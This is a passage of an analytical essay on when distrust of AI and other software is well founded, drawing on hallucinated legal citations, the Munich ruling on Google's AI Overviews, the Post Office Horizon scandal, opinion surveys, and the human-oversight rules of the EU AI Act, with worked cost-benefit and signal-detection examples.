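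So a developer who avoided coding assistants in mid-2025 may have had better evidence than her enthusiastic colleagues, if her work was like the trial developers' work. If she still avoids them at the end of 2026 because of that trial, she is relying on a test of models that are far out of date. She needs a new test, whether or not she believes the survey. She could copy METR's design by flipping a coin before each task to decide whether to use an assistant. With 25 tasks, her margin of error would be roughly three times as wide as METR's with 246, so she could probably detect a threefold speed-up but not a one-fifth saving in time.

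### How fast test scores expire

A sound doubt about AI went out of date within eight months when models improved at ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come with no instructions and no stated goal, so a player has to work out both by exploring. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to a foundation result that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In April there was excellent evidence that AI couldn't figure out an unfamiliar game, but anyone who still said so after the November result was wrong.

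A high score still doesn't tell a user whether the model will do her own work reliably. *Schema* (2026) sets out how the scoring works. For each level it completes, an AI earns

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. Later levels count for more, and extra efficiency on one level can't make up for failing another. An AI that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the human would therefore score only 25%. A score of about 70% could come from an AI that finishes everything with 19% more actions than the human. It could also come from one that is as efficient as the human but fails the last level of every six-level game. Someone who needs an assistant to finish the job will care a lot about the difference.

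Mowshowitz also quotes a score of 100% for Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model was the same, so the setup probably explains most of the 30-point gap. People use language models through different products, with their own instructions and files, so their results can differ from either score. A benchmark result can refute the claim that AI can't do a certain kind of task at all, but a company deciding whether to let AI handle its invoices should try it on some old invoices first.

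### Invented citations

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Invented references are among the easiest to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, but they can be hard to spot. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found a reference with the title and venue of a real paper but entirely the wrong authors. The names belonged to prominent researchers in the field, so a reader who recognized them would have had little reason to check the reference.

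Fabricated references are becoming more common in published work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Fabricated references also appear in papers by researchers who study language models. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe checked the papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one fabricated reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

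These figures count the invented references that authors, reviewers and editors all failed to remove, so they don't measure how often a chatbot invents one. They can rise because more people use AI, even if the models are improving. They are better evidence that people don't check enough. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that existing safeguards catch some invented references but let many through.

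Tests of particular tools are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialized legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These tools look up real documents before they answer, so a lawyer might have expected them to be safe. The rates give her a good reason to check the answers, though she would need newer tests to know how far the rates apply to the version she uses.

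Courts now regularly see the results of unchecked AI. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on hallucinated material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill AI. Chatbots have invented more than citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT made up police testimony.

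### When checking pays

Nobody can check everything a chatbot produces, and someone who tried would lose most of the benefit of using it. The rule for checking sepsis alerts works here too, with an allowance for errors that the check misses. If *p* is the chance that an answer contains an error, *L* the cost of acting on the error, *d* the share of errors that a check catches and *c* the cost of the check, then checking pays when

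*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The 17% in the table is the lower of the two rates for legal tools, and the other numbers there are made up.

| What the user checks | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Share caught | Average loss prevented | Cost of check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A legal answer for a court filing | 17% | $2,000 | 80% | $272 | $50 |
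| A fact about a film | 10% | $1 | 90% | $0.09 | $0.50 |
| AI-written code, by skimming it | 10% | $300 | 40% | $12 | $15 |
| The same code, by testing it properly | 10% | $300 | 90% | $27 | $25 |

Checking is worthwhile for the lawyer but not for the film fan. The programmer should either test the code properly or not check it at all, because skimming takes less effort but misses too many errors to be worth doing.

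A better model lowers *p*, but an error still does as much harm. If the chance of an error halved in every row, the programmer could stop testing, but the lawyer should keep checking. She could stop only if the chance fell to about 3%. So when a colleague tells her the new version is much better, she can believe him and still check every answer.

Checking also leaves some risk behind. Suppose someone without a lawyer uses the same legal tool. She can confirm that a case exists, but she can't easily tell whether it supports her argument, so she catches only 20% of the errors. Her check still pays, since it prevents an average loss of $68 and costs $50. But errors she can't detect will cost her another $272 on average. Using the tool makes sense only if

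*V* > *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*

where *V* is what she gains from the tool compared with her next best option, before counting its errors. Here the right side is $322. If a legal aid clinic would help her for free, refusing the AI is perfectly sensible. If her only alternative is to write the filing alone, her own mistakes might cost her more than the AI's.

### Who should do the checking

The person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Without that order, they would have borne the cost of the checking he had skipped. UNC Law Library also describes a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. This is fair to lawyers,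 who have the training to check citations and who gain the time AI saves. It is harder on people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison (2025) quotes.

A German case raised the question of whether an AI provider can leave the checking to its users. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had mixed the publisher up with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to connected them. On May 28, the regional court LG München I (2026) held Google directly liable for the false statements and barred it from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

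Google had argued that users could check the links and already knew that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly" (translated in Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The court replied that whoever makes a statement is usually still liable for it, even if readers could disprove it by further research. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

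The rule for when to check supports the court on this point. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the overview is wrong, and that an error would lead her to avoid the publisher and lose $5 by buying a worse magazine. Opening the links costs her $1 in time and would catch 90% of errors, so checking prevents an average loss of only about 23 cents, and she is right not to do it. But the publisher would also lose, say, $30 from the missed sale, and counting that loss raises the figure to $1.58. The check is then worth more than it costs, but the reader has no reason to do it. Google can compare the overview with its sources once for everyone who would see the same text.

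Google can't check every overview by hand before anyone sees it. The court suggested that a duty to check might begin only when someone complains. The publisher and its subsidiary had complained twice in early February, and according to PPC Land, a search on February 10 still produced much the same claims. By then Google knew which statements to check, but a new reader didn't know that anyone disputed them.

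Marai and colleagues cite the ruling as a sign that the public relies too much on AI. But the court was deciding who was responsible for a false statement, and didn't measure how many people believed it. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found AI Overviews regularly give incorrect information and make claims their cited sources don't support. A link is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true unless somebody opens it and checks the source.

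Google said it would appeal, and another German court has taken a different view of AI Overviews. On June 1, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's complaint about overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents, reasoning that users understand an overview as a summary of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this approach and warns that wider liability could push companies to block too much. However, SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) points out that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the perfume overviews largely matched the pages they linked to. In the Munich case, a reader who took the overview at face value would have believed something that no source had claimed.

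## Who decides which distrust is irrational

The Munich publisher could show that Google's overview was false because anyone could open the linked pages and see that they didn't support it. The sub-postmasters who ran most of Britain's local post offices had no comparable way to check Horizon, the conventional (non-AI) accounting software that the Post Office introduced in 1999. When they said its figures were wrong, the Post Office refused to believe them, made many of them cover losses that had never happened, and prosecuted hundreds for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office was judging doubts about its own system, as are many of the companies and governments that now treat public distrust of AI as a problem to overcome.

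### Shortfalls that existed only in the software

Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded a branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to pay the shortfall. Suppose a customer pays in £500 and a bug records the deposit twice. Horizon's cash total rises by £1,000 but the cash in the till rises by only £500, so the sub-postmaster seems to owe £500 although nobody has taken anything.

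A sub-postmaster could count her cash and check her receipts, but she couldn't see Fujitsu's log of known errors in the Horizon accounting software or find out whether its staff had changed her branch's accounts remotely. Many sub-postmasters later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. A thief might also blame the software, so one complaint proved little. The same complaint from hundreds of people who had never met was much stronger evidence, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could count the complaints.

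The number of convictions should also have worried the Post Office. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. Horizon might have been revealing thefts that the old paper accounts had missed, or reporting losses that didn't exist. The Post Office assumed the thefts were real, and often prosecuted people without knowing where the money was supposed to have gone.

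The law made a similar assumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Since 2000, courts there have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produces such evidence, the side relying on the computer must then show that it was working correctly.

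A shortfall can be weak evidence of theft even when the software usually works. Suppose that in one year Horizon creates a serious false shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches, and sub-postmasters steal from another 20. The software has worked properly in 99.5% of branches, but 50 of the 70 shortfalls, or 71%, are false. A court that knew only the 99.5% figure could easily convict innocent people.

A sub-postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence she needed. The Post Office was also the supposed victim and the investigator, and it prosecuted most of the cases in England and Wales. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who had blamed Horizon for the shortfalls at her Surrey branch, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped the case would dissuade others from joining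 the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

The sub-postmasters had to sue together to get a proper look at the evidence. According to Computer Weekly, 555 of them fought the Post Office in the High Court from 2018, before the judge Peter Fraser. In December 2019 he ruled that Horizon contained bugs that had caused false shortfalls, that its original version was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. He described the Post Office's denials as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

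In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It said the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown on Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove there was none. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. According to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*, the report found that at least 13 people are thought to have taken their own lives because of the scandal, and at least 59 more had contemplated it. Williams concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that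 the original Horizon could make errors.

The sub-postmasters' distrust was warranted long before any court agreed with them. A sub-postmaster who knew she hadn't taken the money and had checked her own books had excellent evidence against the software. The Post Office couldn't check her memory, so it had some reason to be suspicious of the first few people who complained, but much less once many people had complained.

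### Changing the presumption

Lawyers and politicians still disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. The Ministry of Justice said that the miscarriages of justice were "down to deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and that no change to the presumption would stop someone from misleading a court. That is true, and the old rule might not have stopped it either, since Fujitsu employees testified for the prosecution that Horizon was reliable. But the presumption made hiding evidence easier, because it may let a prosecutor say nothing about whether a system works instead of having to produce evidence that the defense can attack.

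In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back the 1984 rule. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that the presumption can in effect reverse the criminal burden of proof, and that a lone defendant has little chance of finding a flaw in a large company's software. In March she proposed a narrower amendment.

The justice minister Baroness Levitt agreed that the problem was serious but opposed the amendment. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), she said that an estimated 90% of criminal cases involve some kind of computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial. She argued that if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, defense lawyers would make them do it, and a rape prosecution might collapse because a foreign social media company wouldn't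 certify its messaging system.

Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026) records a good reply to this. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read from a letter in which Levitt herself had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. He pointed out that these countries' courts still function. Levitt said the comparisons needed more work, which seems fair, since a rule that looks strict on paper can require little more than a signed form.

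She offered to ask the committee that writes the criminal courts' procedural rules for new safeguards and fuller disclosure in cases where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti accepted and withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in place. In June 2026 that committee, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the committee probably can require prosecutors to disclose more but can't abolish the presumption.

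Disclosure may matter more. In the March part of Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how someone could challenge a computer's output without access to the system that produced it. Levitt answered that the burden moves to the prosecution once the defendant raises a real issue. That doesn't fully answer the question, because a defendant often needs the records to find the issue. Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021) proposed addressing this with disclosure in two stages. The side relying on a computer would first hand over basic material, such as a record of the computer's known errors, and would have to disclose more if that material raised doubts. Under such a rule, Misra's lawyers could have started from Fujitsu's error log.

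In the same March debate, Lord Beamish said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. Beamish also said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself over Horizon. The Post Office might have had a reasonable case about Capture, which was a different program, but after Horizon few people would believe it without independent evidence.

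### Three kinds of doubt about AI

Most people who distrust AI have weaker evidence than the sub-postmasters had against Horizon. They haven't caught a particular system making a mistake, and when pollsters ask about "AI", respondents may be thinking of anything from chatbots to killer robots. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the public's distrust as a whole is rational. Pollsters get more useful answers when they ask more specific questions.

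For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found through lists of people who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It also asked about particular worries.

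| | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job losses | 56% | 25% |

A lack of expertise can't be the only reason for the doubts in the second and third rows, because experts worry about inaccurate information at least as much as the public does, and most of them don't trust the companies either. Someone who saw only the first row could miss this and conclude that the public is afraid because it doesn't understand AI.

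The large gap is over jobs, and the experts might be right about them. They may know more about what AI can't yet do. But they also work in a field that AI has made richer, while a translator or call center worker might expect to lose by it. The two groups could agree about what will happen to employment and still feel differently about it. Better technology can also add to the worry about jobs. As translation systems become more accurate, a translator has more reason to fear for her income, even though she has less reason to doubt the translations.

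Pew collected those answers in 2024. When it asked the public the first question again in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup asked about companies more directly in surveys for Bentley University. The share of people who trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Most people still expressed distrust, but a fixed phobia of machines would not explain the increase in trust.

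### Calling people Luddites

Critics of people who resist new technology often call them technophobes or Luddites. "Technophobia" implies that the person has a psychological problem, so her reasons hardly matter. Someone could have such a fear, just as someone can fear flying while knowing that it is safe. But to show this, a critic would have to find out what she believes about the technology and whether she is still afraid after learning that those beliefs are wrong. A survey answer of "more concerned than excited" is far too little evidence, and so is her refusal to use the technology. Woods's term "robophobia" has the same weakness when he applies it to people whose evidence he hasn't examined.

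The original Luddites had reasons for attacking machines. In 1811, stocking knitters in and around Nottinghamshire began breaking the frames of certain employers. They knew the machines well, since knitters had used frames for about two centuries. They mainly objected that these employers were making shoddy goods, cutting pay and hiring people who hadn't served an apprenticeship. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). In Yorkshire, by contrast, the workers who finished woolen cloth attacked machines they expected to replace them, and they were right, even if cheaper cloth was good for everyone else.

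In 1812 Parliament made it punishable by death to break knitting frames, as the Luddites were doing. Most of the knitters couldn't vote. That doesn't justify smashing machines, but calling someone a Luddite is a poor way to show that she has misunderstood a technology.

Modern policy documents use milder words. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, says that critical sectors such as health care have been slow to adopt AI for several reasons, including "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The lack of standards could itself be a good reason for the distrust. A hospital that had bought Epic's first sepsis model based on Epic's own figures might well hesitate before buying the next product.

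In the same year, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published a report on British attitudes subtitled *Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption*. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. The donations don't make its survey wrong, and distrust may well slow adoption. But the subtitle assumes that faster adoption is good, which is part of what some of the doubters dispute. A neutral report would also cover which uses of AI people are right to refuse.

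An interest in the outcome is a reason to check someone's claim, but not to reject it. Waymo has an interest in persuading people that its cars are safe, but insurance researchers reached a similar conclusion. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model failed outside testing, but its figures for the second model held up. Doubters can have interests too. A taxi drivers' union that warns about robotaxis may be protecting its members' jobs, and a lawyer who says only humans can draft contracts is defending her fees. The Post Office's mistake was to remain the final judge of complaints about its own software for as long as it could.

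### The deficit model and the Cumbrian sheep farmers

The belief that people oppose a technology because they don't know enough about it is called the deficit model. Sociologists of science coined the term to criticize scientists and officials who thought that better public education would bring more support. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Nick Allum, Patrick Sturgis and colleagues pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science tended to view it slightly more favorably. The link was weak, so knowledge explains little of why people disagree, but it was in the direction the deficit model predicts.

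The classic case against the model is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In 1986, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills there. The government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep and said the ban would last about three weeks. Wynne interviewed the farmers and described what followed in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

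The scientists expected contamination in the sheep to fall quickly because they assumed caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which trap it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants keep taking up caesium and sheep keep eating the plants. The government had to extend the ban, and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. To test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, scientists also fenced sheep into plots for comparison. Farmers said the sheep were used to roaming open hills and would do badly in pens. The scientists went ahead, but later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason the farmers had given.

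Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Officials insisted that it came from Chernobyl. Scientists later attributed about half of the caesium to other sources, including that fire and weapons tests. The farmers couldn't have measured this themselves, but they remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire, which gave them a reasonable basis for doubting official reassurances.

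More education in physics would not have removed the farmers' doubts, because the scientists' mistakes were about soil and sheep. But the case doesn't show that public distrust is generally well informed. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that the farmers were experts without certificates on the matter in dispute. A radiologist who says that a program misses a certain kind of tumor is in a similar position, and so is a benefits claimant who has seen software repeatedly misread her payslips. Someone who distrusts both programs because of a film about killer robots isn't drawing on such expertise.

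Research on AI fits the deficit model less well. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI and measured how willing they were to use it. People who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, both in data comparing countries and in six further studies. Most people they surveyed expected the opposite.

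People who knew less about AI didn't rate its abilities more highly, and they weren't less worried about its ethics or its effects on humanity. Tully and her co-authors attribute this group's enthusiasm to a sense of magic, since a program that writes a poem is more impressive to someone who has no idea how it works. The difference appeared only for tasks that seem to require human qualities, such as writing poetry. For tasks such as analyzing test results, people who knew more were, if anything, more enthusiastic.

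So teaching people about AI could raise or lower their willingness to use it, depending on the task. That is roughly how calibrated trust would look, although the study didn't measure whether the systems deserved to be used. It also found only a general correlation between literacy and receptivity, so it doesn't show that any particular skeptic is well informed. Still, a company that assumes its critics are ignorant has the correlation backwards, since people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. Tully and her co-authors note that companies may benefit from marketing to people with lower AI literacy and that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal, and a company with that incentive is in a poor position to complain that the public doesn't understand its products.

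This is compatible with Pew's finding that experts, who know far more about AI than the public, are also much more excited about it. People who are excited about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and those who do have more to gain from it. Neither explanation applies to someone who just scores well on a test of AI literacy.

### Trusting the inspectors

Few people can check an AI system for themselves, however much they learn about the technology. Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that they shouldn't have to. Most people don't know how a plane's engines work, but they board it because they believe that regulators inspect planes and that someone will be held accountable for a crash. Knowles and Richards think the public distrusts AI largely because it has no such system of rules and enforcement, and that explaining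 a particular model to its users won't make up for this. They want companies to document their systems in a form that outside auditors can check, and regulators to do their job where the public can see it.

On this account, someone can reasonably distrust an AI system that is excellent, because nobody she trusts has the power to check it. Pew's results fit this idea but don't prove it: most experts lack confidence in the companies despite understanding the technology. Regulation also doesn't guarantee trust, since many people distrust nuclear power even though governments regulate it heavily. And if an inspector is incompetent or too close to the industry, the public's trust would be misplaced.

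Auditors also have to decide what to check. The care-management score that underrated how ill Black patients were would have passed an audit that checked only its cost predictions. Knowles, Jasmine Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, warn that official lists of what makes AI trustworthy may reflect the concerns of privileged people and miss marginalized groups' legitimate reasons for distrust. They argue that refusing to trust can be a rational form of resistance for people mistreated by powerful institutions.

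The objection to this argument is that a group's history doesn't show that a given tool is unsafe. Acting on justified distrust can also do serious harm. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker, in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), estimated that news of the syphilis study made older Black men across the country less willing to see doctors, which cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. Their distrust was justified, but the doctors they avoided could have helped many of them.

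History should affect how likely a person thinks it is that a tool is unsafe before she has seen any evidence about it. How much an audit should then change her mind depends on who carried it out. Let *u* be the chance she starts with and *f* the share of unsafe tools that the audit wrongly passes. If any audit passes 95% of safe tools, the chance that a tool is unsafe after it has passed is

*u* × *f* / (*u* × *f* + (1 − *u*) × 0.95)

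Suppose one patient initially puts the chance that an AI tool is unsafe at 30% because of what her family has been through, while her neighbor puts it at 5%. Suppose also that an independent audit passes 10% of unsafe tools and the developer's own audit passes 80%.

| | Before any audit | After the developer's audit | After an independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First patient | 30% | 27% | 4% |
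| Her neighbor | 5% | 4% | 0.6% |

The developer's audit should hardly reassure the first patient. The independent audit should reassure her a great deal, leaving her about as confident as her neighbor is after seeing the developer's audit. She is making a mistake if she still puts the risk at 30% after an audit that tested the tool on people like her and that she accepts is independent. A hospital is also mistaken if it calls her irrational after showing her only the developer's audit.

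### When the public is wrong

The public misjudges risks too. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various things kill Americans. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones. A robotaxi crash is more dramatic than a crash caused by a tired commuter, so there is good reason to expect people to make the same error about AI.

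Such errors can kill people. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that the switch caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. By the end of that year, many travelers had exchanged a small risk for a larger one and had exposed their passengers and other road users to it. Some may have found it sensible to avoid airports for the first few weeks, when nobody knew whether more attacks were coming.

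When refusing a system puts other people at risk, their interests count too, and calling the distrust a form of resistance doesn't address them. If a city keeps a worse ambulance dispatch system because residents dislike the company that makes the better one, some of the people who die as a result will have had no objection to the company. The residents could still be right if the company hides its failures, since its system might then be worse than it looks. So they need to say whether they doubt the performance figures or accept them and object to something else. If they accept the figures, they should be willing to say how many additional deaths their objection justifies.

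### Saying beforehand what would settle it

Both sides of such a dispute can avoid judging in their own favor by making commitments before they see the results. The commitments they can make depend on what is in doubt.

| Doubt | What the organization can state in advance | What the doubter can state in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system makes too many mistakes | The error rate, as measured by outsiders, at which it will withdraw the system | The error rate, for people like her, at which she would accept it |
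| The company will hide its mistakes | Which records it will hand over after a complaint, and who will decide the complaint | Which records and which judge would satisfy her |
| The system will cost people their jobs | Who will share in the savings, and what displaced workers will get | The terms she would accept, or that she would accept none |

The first row is the easiest to fill in because people can measure error rates, though they may still argue about what counts as an error. The Post Office could have made a commitment from the second row, such as promising that an outside accountant would examine Fujitsu's error log if 20 branches reported unexplained shortfalls within a year. If Horizon had been sound, the examination would have cost little and might have exposed some real thieves. In return, sub-postmasters could have agreed to pay any shortfall that the accountant traced to their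 own mistakes.

Standards for jobs or fairness are harder to state because no measurement can settle them. A translator who says she wouldn't accept being replaced on any terms isn't being irrational, but her objection is no longer about the quality of machine translation, and she should acknowledge it when the machine does well. Similarly, a company that can't name any result that would count against its system has no grounds for calling people who doubt the system irrational.

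## Human oversight and the skeptical reviewer

The European Union's AI Act will make doubting an AI system part of some people's jobs. Article 14 requires that people be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants and those banks use to assess credit. An overseer might be a recruiter who reviews an AI's ranking of candidates or a radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan.

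The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies a system to enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular case, and to stop the system altogether. The supplier must enable them to "remain aware" of the risk of automation bias.

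None of this applies yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer to delay it. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement will now apply from December 2, 2027. Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI embedded in products, which would include many medical devices.

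Article 14 warns of over-trust but not of algorithm aversion. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where doing so would increase the risks or make the system perform worse, but the final text left this out. The omission is understandable in a law about the dangers of AI. Still, the stated purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a doctor can harm a patient by rejecting a correct warning as well as by accepting a false all-clear.

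The AI Act's warning about over-trust may not achieve much either. The clause requires only awareness of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine its legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

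### Ability and threshold

A reviewer who rarely objects to an AI's output might be bad at spotting errors, or might want strong evidence before objecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes distinguishing these explanations with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates reviewers' ability to tell bad outputs from good ones from how much evidence they need before flagging one.

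Suppose each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and we can put a number on that impression. For correct outputs the numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs the curve has the same shape but an average of *d*′, so a larger *d*′ means a more able reviewer. She flags everything above her threshold, *t*. Then

share of errors caught = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*′)

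share of correct outputs flagged = 1 − Φ(*t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A trusting reviewer and a skeptical one are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the skeptic has a lower threshold for flagging an output. Each flagged output gets a second look, so each false alarm leads to one needless review. The table also includes three other reviewers.

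| Reviewer | *d*′ | Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Agrees with the AI | Verdict is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 97% | 96% |
| Skeptical | 1.5 | 0.75 | 15 | 222 | 76% | 77% |
| Never flags anything | – | – | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| Flags 24% at random | 0 | – | 5 | 233 | 76% | 75% |
| More able | 2.5 | 1.5 | 17 | 65 | 92% | 93% |

The skeptic catches about nine more errors than the trusting reviewer and raises about 200 more false alarms. She is the better reviewer if a missed error is worse than about 21 false alarms. It probably is when the AI looks for tumors, but probably not when it suggests tags for holiday photos.

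A manager who wanted reviewers to agree with the AI at least 90% of the time would label the skeptic averse, even though she recognizes errors exactly as well as her trusting colleague. The same manager would give the highest rating to a reviewer who approved everything without looking. Measuring how often reviewers are right doesn't help, because 98% of the outputs are correct, so someone who approves them all will be right 98% of the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that simple measures of accuracy often fail to separate ability from threshold.

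Setting a maximum for agreement has the opposite problem. Green found official guidance, including some from the UK's data protection regulator, under which a decision may count as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. A reviewer could satisfy such a rule by flagging a random 24% of outputs. He would agree with the AI as often as the skeptic does, but catch a third as many errors. (Guo and colleagues would call his problem discrimination loss, since he objects often enough but in the wrong cases.)

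The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what they cost. If there are *k* correct outputs for every wrong one, and a missed error costs as much as *R* needless reviews, it is

*t*\* = *d*′/2 + ln(*k*/*R*) / *d*′

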